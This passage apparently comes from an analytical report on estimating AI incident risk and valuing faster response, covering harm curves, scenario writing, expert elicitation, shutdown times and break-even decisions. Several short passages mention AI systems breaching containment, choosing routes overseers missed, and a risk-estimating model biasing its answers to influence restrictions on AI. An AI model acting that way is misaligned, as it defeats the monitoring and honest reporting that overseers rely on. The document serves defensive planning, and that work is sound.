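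This is because the saving rises much more when the doubling time falls from 16 hours to 8 than it falls when the doubling time rises from 16 to 24. Jensen's inequality is the general rule that, when a curve bends upwards, the average of its values is higher than its value at the average input. The rule also applies to response times. When harm doubles every 8 hours, a process that always takes 72 hours leads to $51 million of harm, while one that takes 48 or 96 hours with equal probability leads to an average of $208 million.

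A simulation avoids this error only if it draws the extreme cases often enough. Murray and colleagues describe unbounded quantities with a PERT distribution, a hump-shaped curve defined by its lowest, most likely and highest values. If those values are doubling times of 8, 16 and 24 hours, the average saving is only about $3.2 million, because the simulation rarely draws a time close to 8 hours. This is about one-eighth of the saving in the two-case example, even though the doubling times have the same range and average. The developer should therefore ask specialists how likely the fast case is, as well as how fast it could be.

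They should also ask whether a range describes uncertainty about the average or differences between incidents. If all the specialists were sure that doubling times average 16 hours, a simulation based on their uncertainty would draw only values close to 16 and return about $2.1 million, even if half of all incidents doubled every 8 hours. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates cover only uncertainty about the average, so they probably underestimate the risk when rare incidents cause most of the damage. They mention but don't use one remedy, a simulation with two loops. The outer loop draws values for what the developer doesn't know, such as the share of incidents that spread fast, and the inner loop draws individual incidents.

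### Dark speculation

This arithmetic is useful only once someone has thought of the scenario. Carpenter and colleagues propose a routine they call "dark speculation", in which one group writes a detailed story about a catastrophe and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely it is in a given period and how much it would cost. The organisers add the result to their estimate of the total risk, publish it and commission another story.

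The idea comes from a US government programme that requires insurers to estimate their losses from invented terrorist attacks. In one example, a car bomb scatters radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The scenario gives the size of the bomb and the direction of the wind, so an insurer can look up which of its customers are in the affected area. A vague scenario such as "terrorists attack a city" or "an AI agent causes chaos" would be much less useful to an underwriter.

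Writers and underwriters should be separate groups because their tasks need different attitudes. Writers try to make a catastrophe convincing, and after weeks on a story, they may find it hard to admit that it is almost impossible. Underwriters can accept that an event would be terrible and still give it a tiny probability. Carpenter and colleagues warn that without this scepticism, one frightening story could raise the estimated risk enough for a regulator to ban or delay a technology by mistake.

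But they assume, without testing it, that the two groups judge independently. Underwriters read the same news as everyone else, and those whose employers sell AI insurance might have a reason to price the risk high. The mathematical case for speculation also depends on an assumption, that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. If they do, an analyst who skips the exercise but would have noticed a share π of the imagined risks anyway underestimates the expected loss from those risks by a share 1 − π. If underwriters consistently overprice events that have never happened, each new scenario makes the total less accurate.

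To value faster response, the scenario's writers would have to date each step and include a point at which somebody could have intervened. The underwriters could then estimate the loss under both a slow and a fast response. Suppose they put the loss at $200 million if the incident is contained after 72 hours and $30 million if it is contained after 12, with a probability of 1 in 500 a year. A duty team that shortens containment from 72 hours to 12 would then reduce the expected loss from this scenario by $340,000 a year.

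### Missing scenarios and vivid ones

A list of scenarios may omit the most serious incident. Murray and colleagues set the probability of all unlisted routes to zero for simplicity, although they don't claim to have found every route. Workshop participants thought that many current methods give only a lower bound on the risk because they leave out some scenarios. This is true only if the estimates for the listed scenarios aren't too high, and dramatic scenarios can easily inflate them.

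Adding detail makes a story more believable but less likely. Suppose there is a 1% chance this year that an AI agent shuts down a hospital somewhere. A more detailed story might add that it happens at Christmas, in a children's hospital, with a contractor's password. If each of these three details would be true in one case out of ten, the chance of the whole story is 1 in 100,000. An underwriter who finds the story convincing and gives it a 1% chance overestimates its probability a thousandfold. An underwriter who estimates the story's probability correctly, but treats it as the only way an agent could shut down a hospital, underestimates the risk of a shutdown by the same factor. It is safer to use the detailed story to estimate the loss and the whole category of similar events to estimate the probability.

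Carpenter and colleagues accept that scenario writers will tend to choose events that are dramatic, resemble past incidents or fall within their own specialities. They recommend using varied teams and auditing how they come up with scenarios. They argue that even biased speculation is better than none if it produces new scenarios, though this also depends on the pricing being roughly right.

The developer could also avoid telling the scenario writers which measure is under review. A security team that wants the duty team funded may unintentionally write incidents that begin on a Friday night and take two days to get out of control. If outsiders unaware of the proposal wrote 20 scenarios, the number in which the duty team changed the outcome would be a fairer measure of its value.

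New near misses offer a rough check on what the tree leaves out. If four of the next ten follow a route that isn't in the tree, it may be missing the routes behind about 40% of near misses, although with ten cases the 95% interval runs from 12% to 74%. The developer could then add a branch for "something else", known as a leak probability, but would still have to guess its harm curve. Serious incidents may also take unlisted routes more often than near misses do, because nobody has defended those routes. Carpenter and colleagues point out that an AI system with harmful goals might deliberately choose a route its overseers hadn't imagined, so they suggest keeping some scenarios secret.

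### How quickly people and machines can stop a system

The simulation also needs realistic response times, and the published figures for AI systems range from seconds to hours. Much of the difference comes from when timing starts. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of somebody deciding to intervene. That figure excludes the time taken to detect the problem and make the decision. Under the rule that eWeek reported, staff have up to 30 minutes to establish that an alert is false, about 50 times as long as the halt takes.

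A halt can also fail. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitors flagged a breach by one of OpenAI's models within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown didn't work and the model ran for another two and a half hours. An immediate, working shutdown would have stopped the model in under 16 minutes. A simulation should include a branch in which the halt fails, with a much longer response time. OpenAI designed Control Room to stop model output if Control Room itself goes down. This makes such a failure less likely, but it also means a fault in Control Room can interrupt legitimate work.

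*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system that automates the whole response, including detection. After an agent uses a tool, the system checks the result against rules in plain English, such as one against copying sensitive files into an unprotected folder. If the agent has broken a rule, the system instructs it to undo the damage and end the task. It then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future. The check took about 7 to 12 seconds, and containment and recovery took another 11 to 26 seconds. The system detected all 143 incidents in a simulated home and 44 of 47 in a web browser.

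These results show how fast a machine can respond to a problem that somebody has already described. Xiao and colleagues wrote the rules by hand for the kinds of incident in their tests. When a language model wrote them instead, detection rates were between 85% and 96%. The system couldn't restore deleted files, so some harm was permanent. The agent that caused the incident also did both the check and the repair, which is reasonable for a careless agent but risky for one that is hiding something.

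Constant checking also slows work and uses computing power. Harmless tasks took 40% to 44% longer in the *AIR* tests, and OpenAI's expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Xiao and colleagues found no false alarms in 85 harmless tasks, but by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as 3.5%, or 35,000 per million tasks.

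Most organisations don't seem to know how quickly they could act. ISACA (2026), a professional association for people who work in IT auditing and security, polled more than 3,400 of them. Of these, 56% didn't know how fast they could halt an AI system in a security incident, 32% thought they could do it within an hour, and 7% said it would take longer. A fifth didn't know who would be responsible if an AI system caused harm. In ISACA's European results, 59% didn't know how fast they could halt a system. IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI* reports that 39% of the global respondents didn't know whether their organisation had a documented shutdown process.

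These answers are beliefs, and people who have never tried to shut a system down may be too optimistic. Counting only those who gave a time would make the result look much better, because 82% of them said an hour or less. ISACA sells training and qualifications in AI security, so it benefits if employers worry about these gaps.

| Evidence | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control Room, according to OpenAI | Decision to intervene | Model output stops | 35 seconds |
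| Experiment by Xiao and colleagues | Check after an agent's action | Agent finishes the repair | 17 to 38 seconds |
| OpenAI breach reported by Forkast | Breach | Model stops running | About 2 hours 45 minutes |
| Poll by ISACA | Not specified | AI system halted | Within an hour, according to 32% |

In the running example, a 35-second halt would replace only the last four hours of the response. Without the duty team, containment would take 68 hours instead of 72, because an engineer would still need 48 hours to notice the problem and the executive another 20 to order the shutdown. Saving those four hours is worth $15 million if harm doubles every 8 hours, and almost nothing if the agent finished copying the database on the first day. The duty team's larger saving comes almost entirely from noticing the incident and authorising the shutdown sooner.

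Authorisation is slow partly because organisations haven't agreed on what should trigger it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It also warns that containment may not work if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. It recommends that developers set out who escalates what to whom, and practise these procedures regularly.

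Some decisions should take longer than others. Gruetzemacher favours automatic cut-offs for accidents, such as AI systems that interact too fast for people to follow, but wants deliberate, authorised escalation against a system that is actively resisting control. The most extreme measures, such as shutting down a power grid, could themselves cause a catastrophe. Gruetzemacher argues that officials will be more willing to approve drastic measures if society can cope with the disruption. Similarly, a company manager with a tested backup can reasonably switch off an agent on weak evidence.

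In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through an invented incident, which can show how long they take to recognise it and find someone with the authority to act. Nobody touches the system, so the developer needs a live drill with a planted fault to measure how long the shutdown takes. In both kinds of exercise, an observer should record when the alert arrived, when somebody recognised it as real and when the order came. In a live drill, the observer should also record when the agent stopped. The simulation needs these times, and a discussion of lessons learned doesn't provide them.

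A few drills leave a lot of uncertainty. If the duty team met its 12-hour target in all ten drills, it could still miss the target in up to 26% of real incidents, at 95% confidence. If the missed incidents took 72 hours, as incidents do now, the average saving in the two-case example would fall from $26 million to $19 million.

Drills can also overstate how well a team responds if staff expect them. Staff who know that every alarm this week is a test incident will stop the agent at once, and a team that stops the agent at every alarm would get a perfect score. The developer should run some drills unannounced, at night and at weekends, and mix in alerts about harmless activity that staff should leave alone.

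## Expert judgement about rare incidents

Drills can measure how fast a team acts, but many other numbers in a scenario model come from someone's judgement. If a developer just asks its head of security how often a serious incident will happen, the answer might depend on that week's news, and nobody could check the reasoning later. Expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or quantities from specialists, reduces some of these errors and records the reasoning so that others can check it for the errors that remain.

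### Three elicitation protocols

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. A facilitator gives every expert the same briefing, and each expert writes down an estimate and the reasons for it without seeing anyone else's. The facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers, usually over two or three rounds. Anonymity gives a junior engineer less reason to defer to a famous professor, and the written reasons show when two people disagree only because they read the question differently. The method is slow, and *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) puts a typical three-round study at three to four months.

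A panel can still converge on a shared mistake, and a Delphi study usually can't detect one. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran three rounds with 272 experts in late 2025. On average, the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody added new safeguards. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If the 18 risks were independent, the implied chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more. Because the categories overlap, it could be much lower, but not below the 21.5% the panel gave to dangerous AI capabilities alone. Saeri and colleagues describe their numbers as beliefs rather than calibrated frequencies, and a developer shouldn't use them as a base rate.

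*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes a procedure whose name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts first research the question and answer it alone. They then discuss their differences with a facilitator, and each gives a second, private estimate. The organiser combines the second estimates mathematically, so the experts don't have to agree.

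IDEA also splits each question into four parts to counter overconfidence. An expert estimating how many records an agent could copy in an hour gives a lowest plausible value (say 2,000), a highest (50,000), a best guess (10,000), and a confidence that the truth lies between the first two (70%). People told to give a 90% range tend to make it too narrow. Letting them choose the confidence level avoids some of this error, and the analyst can rescale everyone's ranges to the same level afterwards. In one test, 76 people in eight groups used IDEA to estimate 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. Pooled estimates almost always beat individual ones, and the discussion round improved both. But researchers could soon check these events, unlike an AI disaster.

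The third protocol, Roger Cooke's classical model, scores the experts. They answer a set of "seed" questions to which the organiser knows the answers and they don't. For each question, an expert gives a median and a 90% range, whose ends are the values that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below and a 5% chance of exceeding. The organiser then weights each expert by

calibration score × information score

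The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. The information score is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff get no weight.

Over 20 seed questions, the truth should fall outside a well-calibrated expert's 90% ranges about twice. If the misses are spread evenly above and below the ranges, and the other answers evenly around the medians, the calibration scores are:

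| Misses out of 20 | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0.0000014 |

Information scores usually differ much less between experts than calibration scores do, so an expert can't make up for bad calibration by giving precise estimates. The method guards against giving the most weight to the most confident or prestigious expert.

In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke tested performance weighting on 33 earlier studies. They set the weights using some of the seed questions and scored the results on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. This is fairly strong evidence, although Cooke invented the method and the test covers only questions with known answers. The choice of weights also doesn't always matter much. In a sea-level study of 22 ice specialists that Lorenz and Fritz re-examined, both kinds of weight gave similar medians for 2050 under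 strong warming.

A developer could write seed questions from its own logs, such as how long the median alert waited last month or how many files an agent opened during a minor incident. Touzet and colleagues recommend calibration for experts on AI risk, but the studies so far have made little use of performance weights.

### What three AI studies asked

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) used IDEA to estimate how much AI would help criminals attack small companies with ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays. The team, led by SaferAI, invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The experts estimated ten factors in SaferAI's risk model at five levels of AI capability, about 50 estimates per expert. They did this twice, with an online discussion in between. According to Murray and colleagues'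 account of the method, the organisers also gave the experts practice questions and had forecasting specialists probe their reasoning.

Even with this help, the answers were uneven in quality. Experts should normally give wider ranges when their estimates are further from the group's average, but the correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the figure supplied for attackers without it. Another gave the same answer at all five levels of capability. The experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps because a probability can't exceed 100%. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

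In the RAND study *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) ran a three-round Delphi with 24 US-based experts in January and February 2025. The experts judged how desirable and feasible 11 categories of legal and policy measures were for making an AI catastrophe less likely. They were most hopeful about voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks, and least hopeful about stricter rules such as mandatory audits. Over the three rounds, they became more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories. These judgements are mainly about preventing incidents, while the duty team's value depends on what happens after one has started.

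Incident response does appear in Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*. After five scoping interviews, 14 experts at a workshop rated the importance of possible projects, and seven others rated the effort each would take. Researchers then counted existing work on each project and calculated

cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

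Frameworks and playbooks for responding to AI incidents ranked third in the published table, with a score of 1.00, but fourth in the raw scores. The table leaves out a higher-scoring project on security audits, which already appeared in the list of most important projects.

The playbooks hold this position because they are relatively easy and neglected. Their importance score was 11.5 on a scale from −10 to 100, compared with 46.9 for a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI. The scale gives extreme ratings a lot of influence, since a rating of 4 out of 5 counts as 10 points and a rating of 5 counts as 100. If one of the 14 experts had raised a 4 to a 5, the average would have risen by 6.4 points. "Effort" included organisational difficulty as well as money, so the final score can't be converted into dollars and compared with the duty team's $5 million.

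None of the three studies measured the value of an hour saved. The SaferAI experts estimated the damage from a successful attack, but not how it would change if the victim contained the attack sooner. A developer can use the protocols from these studies, but has to write its own questions about the value of faster response.

### Language models as extra estimators

Few experts understand both AI and a particular kind of harm, so researchers have tried using language models in their place. Murray and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented professional backgrounds and had it estimate the same ransomware factors. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower, and the resulting estimates of the increase in total risk could differ from the humans' by more than a factor of ten. The model also sometimes predicted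 that a more capable AI would help attackers less, which contradicts the questions' definition of capability.

Lorenz and Fritz used language models for the whole Delphi process and tested the estimates on questions with known answers. The models had to predict an AI agent's success rate on a set of cybersecurity tasks, given the success rates of other agents. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between predictions and results was between 0.91 and 0.98. The average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other agents. However, the models' plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. That is a serious weakness for rare incidents, because the decision may depend on how wide the range is.

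Agreement between simulated experts is also weak evidence. Different personas on the same model gave answers 2.4 percentage points apart in the first round, and only 0.5 points apart after seeing a summary of each other's views. Answers from the same persona on different models were still 4.4 points apart after feedback. Five personas on one model are therefore closer to one opinion than to five. Newer models may make more accurate estimates, but copies of any one model would still share its errors. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by first-round disagreement and differences between models.

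Jackson and colleagues also warn that a language model used to estimate risk may be the same kind of system as the one being assessed. A capable model's estimates could be biased if it recognises that they will affect how people restrict AI. Policymakers may also distrust a machine's risk estimate even if it is accurate. A safer use for language models is to rehearse a study cheaply, so that the organisers find badly worded questions before taking up the experts' time.

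### Asking about an incident that has already begun

Lorenz and Fritz found an ambiguity in the SaferAI ransomware questions when they repeated the finished study with language models. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay $550,000 on average. Experts had to estimate how AI would change the amount paid. In each of the two panels, four of the five simulated experts started from $165,000 (30% of $550,000), the average over all successful attacks, including those where the victim pays nothing. After Lorenz and Fritz stated explicitly that the question covered only victims who pay, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median at every level of capability.

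Experts could easily misread a question about response time in the same way. One expert asked "How much harm would a data theft do by hour 12?" might imagine a theft in progress, while another might allow for the chance that no theft happens. It is clearer to say that an agent began copying customer records at noon on Friday, and then ask how much total harm the incident will cause if it is contained after 1, 12 or 72 hours. The question should also specify the harm metric and whether to include later costs, such as lawsuits over the stolen records.

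Three times are enough to distinguish some very different harm curves. For two of the curves from earlier examples, the answers in millions of dollars would be:

| Containment after | Harm doubles every 8 hours | Harm levels off at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.11 | 1.5 |
| 12 hours | 0.28 | 8.65 |
| 72 hours | 51.2 | 10.0 |

The avoided harm is the last row minus the middle one, but subtracting ranges can give impossible values. If an expert expects $1 million to $9 million of harm by hour 12 and $5 million to $20 million by hour 72, subtracting the extremes gives a range of −$4 million to $19 million, although total harm can't fall over time. The developer should therefore also ask the expert for a range for the difference.

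Next, the developer should ask the people who would carry out the response, including whoever has to authorise a shutdown, how long each stage would take. A monitoring specialist might not know that, even with an earlier alert, a shutdown would be delayed until an absent executive could approve it.

The developer should ask experts about the rate separately and ask for a range. For example, it could ask how many of 10,000 similar companies would have such an incident in a year, and request a lowest value, a highest value, a best guess and a confidence level. A count may be easier to picture than a probability of 0.01%. With a separate question, a frightening estimate of the harm is less likely to push up the estimated rate. The developer can also revise the rate later without repeating the rest of the study, for example by using it as a prior and updating it after a period without incidents.

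Experts can answer questions about harm and response time more easily than questions about incident rates because they have relevant experience. An engineer who knows how fast a database can send out records can set an upper limit on how many an agent could steal in the first hour, even if no agent has ever stolen any. A single company can also check estimates of the basic speeds of harm and response with a test in a closed system or a surprise drill, but it would need centuries of records to check a rate of one incident in 100 years.

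### Combining rates that differ a thousandfold

Suppose three experts estimate the rate of a serious incident at 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 a year. The arithmetic mean is

(0.1 + 0.01 + 0.0001) / 3 ≈ 0.037

and the geometric mean is

(0.1 × 0.01 × 0.0001)^(1/3) ≈ 0.005

In the earlier scenario where the loss was $200 million after 72 hours and $30 million after 12, the duty team avoids $170 million per incident. The method of averaging then determines whether the team is worth its $5 million a year:

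| Method | One incident every | Harm avoided per year |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 27 years | $6.2 million |
| Median | 100 years | $1.7 million |
| Geometric mean | 215 years | $0.8 million |

The arithmetic mean is defensible if the experts have different theories of how incidents happen and each is equally likely to be right. The rate then has a one-in-three chance of being 0.1 a year, and the expected number of incidents is 0.037 a year. The basic equation uses an expected number, so this is the natural average for a budget. Its drawback is that 91% of the total comes from the highest estimate. The mean would hardly move if the third expert changed from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, but one alarmist or careless answer at the top could raise it enough to justify funding the whole team.

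The geometric mean is a reasonable best guess at the true rate if the experts have the same theory and similar evidence, and each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Their errors then tend to cancel out when the estimates are multiplied. The geometric mean gives the lowest estimate as much influence as the highest, but it can give too much influence to an expert who is careless about very small numbers. If the third expert's answer fell to 1 in a million, the geometric mean would drop to 0.001, and an answer of zero would make it zero.

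Even if the geometric mean is the best guess, it shouldn't go straight into the basic equation. Three estimates this far apart leave a lot of uncertainty about the true rate, and the higher possible rates raise the expected number of incidents more than the lower ones reduce it. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard error calculated from the three answers, the expected rate is about 0.036, so using the geometric mean can understate the expected harm several times over. This rate is close to the arithmetic mean only by coincidence.

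Before averaging the estimates, the facilitator should find out why they differ. The first expert may be counting every break-in, and the third only those that cost more than $100 million. In that case, both could be right, and the average would describe neither kind of incident. If the experts still disagree after discussing this, the developer should report all three rates alongside any average.

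### Does skill on common events carry over?

The main objection is that experts can show their skill only on events that happen fairly often. Seed questions and forecasting tournaments, in which people compete to predict world events, may not reveal who is good at estimating a risk of 1 in 10,000.

The usual scoring methods barely distinguish a 1% forecast from a 0.01% forecast. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. When a rare event doesn't occur, a 1% forecast scores 0.0001 and a 0.01% forecast scores almost exactly zero. For an event that does occur, forecasting 70% instead of 60% improves the score by 0.07, about 700 times as much. A forecaster could therefore win a tournament while being wrong by a factor of a hundred about every rare event in it.

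Good forecasters and specialists also disagree widely about extreme risks. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about 3%. The median for superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events, was 0.38%. Their records are a reason to take the lower figure seriously, but they earned those records on much more ordinary questions. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought superforecasters could match specialists on some estimates, but weren't sure this would hold for technical questions about AI.

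Estimates also become less stable further from known cases. Lorenz and Fritz found that their simulated panels stayed close to human panels near familiar baselines and diverged on longer extrapolations. For sea level in 2300 under strong warming, the medians from the two language models differed by a factor of 2.6. At least one of the models must be far off, though the disagreement alone doesn't show which.

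Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can validate a model of catastrophes against catastrophes that haven't happened, and that waiting for them would defeat the purpose. The best response is to break the rare event into more common ones and test the experts on those. In the earlier example of stolen passwords, before the engineers run the replays, experts could estimate the number of near misses, the chance that the agent attacks other machines and the chance that the defences fail. The developer could then score the estimates. For misuse, Jackson and colleagues similarly suggest comparing experts' estimates with trials that measure how much AI helps novice hackers.

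This reply is good but incomplete. If an expert's estimate is double the true value at each of the three steps, the final rate is eight times too high. That error is still much smaller than the thousandfold gap between the three experts who guessed the rate directly. But the breakdown leaves out routes to disaster that nobody has listed, and some steps can't be tested, such as whether a break-in at one company would spread to a whole industry. An expert's good record on the other questions is only weak evidence that they are right about those steps.

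The developer can at least find out how much the untested steps matter. Jackson and colleagues suggest varying each estimate to see whether the result changes, since an error in an estimate that hardly affects the result matters little. Their workshop participants also wanted experts to revise their estimates when the evidence changes, not only on fixed dates. They would do so, for example, after the release of a much more capable model, or after a near miss in which an agent gets past a defence that the experts had expected to hold 99% of the time.

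## Deciding what to spend when the rate is unknown

Even if experts' estimates of the incident rate differ a thousandfold, the developer still has to decide whether to hire the duty team. Break-even analysis allows it to start without an estimate of the rate. The developer divides the team's yearly cost by the harm the team would avoid in each incident, which gives the break-even rate:

break-even rate = C / E[L(T) − L(T−Δ)]

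The next step is to judge whether the true rate is plausibly higher than the break-even rate. This is easier than estimating the true rate precisely, because a rough estimate is enough if it is far from the break-even rate.

### The duty team's break-even rate

The answer depends heavily on how harm grows. With the savings from the earlier harm curves, the $5 million team breaks even at these rates:

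| How harm grows | Saving per incident | Break-even rate | One incident every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponentially, doubling every 24 hours | $0.66 million | 7.6 a year | 7 weeks |
| Linearly, at $50,000 an hour | $3 million | 1.7 a year | 7 months |
| Exponentially, doubling every 8 hours | $51 million | 0.1 a year | 10 years |

The developer's three years without a serious incident put an upper bound of about one a year on the rate. The first two break-even rates, for harm that grows linearly and harm that doubles once a day, are above that bound. If incidents happened 1.7 times a year, for example, the chance of three clean years would be only 1 in 150. So in those two cases the developer can turn the team down without a better estimate of the rate, as long as it would have noticed any incidents.

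If harm doubles every 8 hours, the clean record doesn't settle the matter, and the answer depends on the prior:

| Prior | Mean rate | Chance that the true rate is above break-even | Expected yearly gain from the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.33 | 74% | $12.0 million |
| Jeffreys | 0.17 | 44% | $3.5 million |
| One incident in 20 years | 0.04 | 10% | −$2.8 million |

With the Jeffreys prior, the team's expected savings exceed its cost, even though the true rate is probably too low to justify the team. This is because the distribution of possible rates is skewed, with a median of one incident in 13 years but some much higher rates at which the team would save many times its cost.

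The break-even rate also depends on what else the developer could buy. An on-call officer without better monitoring cuts the response time from 72 hours to 56. If harm doubles every 8 hours, that saves $38.4 million per incident, three-quarters of what the whole team saves. Suppose the officer costs $1 million a year. The rest of the team costs another $4 million a year and saves another $12.5 million per incident, so it breaks even at 0.32 incidents a year, or about one every three years. A developer that compared the full team only with doing nothing could overspend.

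False alarms also raise the break-even rate. If they cost the developer another $5 million a year, the team breaks even at one incident every five years instead of every ten.

### From border security to AI

Analysts of terrorism policy also turned to break-even analysis because they couldn't predict how often attacks would happen. Henry Willis and Tom LaTourrette (2008) applied it to a US rule that required travellers to show passports or similar documents at land borders. Using an insurance industry model, they estimated that terrorism cost the United States an average of $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year. The rule would pay for itself if it reduced that loss by 7% to 13%. If the true risk was half as large, the rule would have to be twice as effective to break even.

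Willis and LaTourrette took the risk from a model and solved for how effective the measure had to be. The developer can do the same. With the Jeffreys mean and harm that doubles every 8 hours, the expected loss is $8.5 million a year, so the team has to prevent at least 59% of it to break even. This version helps when people disagree about how well a measure works, but it still requires an incident rate.

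John Mueller and Mark Stewart (2011) calculated how many attacks a year the extra money the US had spent on homeland security since 2001 would have to stop to be justified. For attacks on the scale of the failed 2010 car bombing in Times Square, the number was 1,667, or more than four a day, and they concluded that the spending was excessive. For attacks a thousand times as costly, the same arithmetic gives fewer than two a year, which is also high but less obviously implausible.

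In October 2025, Brian Jackson and David Frelinger applied this reasoning to AI in a RAND report whose title begins *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness*. RAND says their approach is to work out what must be true for prevention, mitigation and response to be worth their costs. According to Jackson, the report uses past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters to build AI scenarios that cost from millions to billions of dollars.

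A range that wide makes the break-even rate very uncertain. A measure that costs $5 million a year and prevents half of the harm breaks even at ten incidents a year if each costs $1 million, and at one incident in a century if each costs $1 billion. The developer therefore has to know roughly how severe the incidents would be before it can say whether they're common enough to justify the measure.

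Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026) summarises a study that applied break-even analysis to research funding, to test whether a large national investment in research on trustworthy AI could be justified under various assumptions. A $10 billion programme, for instance, would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point. If that chance was only 2% to begin with, the programme would have to halve it, which may be difficult.

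Somebody still has to judge whether the true rate is above the break-even rate, and they may be tempted to pick whichever answer supports a decision already made. An outside price could help. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) argues that the US government should have insurers price severe AI risks, as it already has them price hypothetical terrorist attacks. If several insurers priced the incidents the team covers as though they happened once in 50 years, a developer that needed one every ten years to justify the team's cost would have to explain why it disagreed.

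### Averages, regrets and robust plans

Unlike break-even analysis, some decision methods select an option. The most common is to average over all the plausible rates and choose the option with the highest expected value. With the Jeffreys mean and harm that doubles every 8 hours, the officer has a net value of $5.4 million a year and the full team $3.5 million, so by this method the developer should hire only the officer.

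The best argument for using expected value is that it does well over many decisions. A regulator that uses it to fund a hundred unrelated safety measures will waste money on some, but it should prevent more harm overall than if it ignored the probabilities. A single company that faces one very large risk can't average its results over many decisions. It also has to choose a prior, and the three priors in the table above give results that range from a net loss to a gain of $12 million.

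Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, needs no prior. Regret is the difference between the value of what the developer chose and the value of the best choice, given the true rate. The developer works out the largest regret each choice could bring and picks the choice for which it is smallest. For harm that doubles every 8 hours, the regrets in millions of dollars a year are:

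| Choice | One incident in 200 years | One in 5 years | One a year | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 6.7 | 45.9 | 45.9 |
| Officer, $1 million | 0.8 | 0 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Full team, $5 million | 4.7 | 1.5 | 0 | 4.7 |

Under this method, the developer would choose the full team. That would waste $4.7 million a year if incidents turn out to be very rare, but hiring only the officer could cost the developer $8.5 million a year if they are frequent.

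This method suits a developer whose experts can't agree on probabilities, or a public official whom voters will judge in hindsight. But the result depends on which extreme rates the analyst includes. Without the column for one incident a year, the largest regrets are 6.7, 0.8 and 4.7, and the officer is clearly the best option. A rate of one a year is only just compatible with the clean record, so one of the least likely cases determines the result. Although the calculation leaves out probabilities, analysts can still bring them in when they decide which cases are plausible enough to list.

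Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, is a method for finding a plan that does acceptably well across many possible futures. Analysts simulate each plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, find the conditions in which it fails, then change the plan to deal with them.

The simulations would show that the full team fails to break even mainly when harm grows slowly. If harm doubles every 12 hours, the team breaks even at 0.8 incidents a year, which is close to the upper bound. If it doubles every 16 hours, the break-even rate is 2.4 a year. The developer could therefore hire the officer now and decide in advance what would lead it to hire the rest of the team. If tests showed that harm could double every 6 hours, the extra $4 million would break even at one incident in 16 years.

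I think this is the most useful of these methods for a developer that expects to learn more soon, because the plan can be revised as evidence comes in. But it takes more work than the others, and it can mislead people who treat the simulated futures as equally likely. A plan that succeeds in 90% of the simulations may still fail in the most probable ones. The method also doesn't help much with an incident that ends before the developer sees the warning sign it was waiting for.

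### Irreversible losses and fat tails

The case for precaution is strongest when a loss would be permanent. Suppose a manager gets an alert that an agent may be about to delete the only copy of data worth $10 million. Halting the agent costs $5,000 if the alert is false. Halting is worthwhile if the chance that the alert is real exceeds $5,000 divided by $10 million, or 1 in 2,000. Even if 98% of the monitor's alerts are false, the chance is 1 in 50, so the manager should stop the agent first and investigate afterwards.

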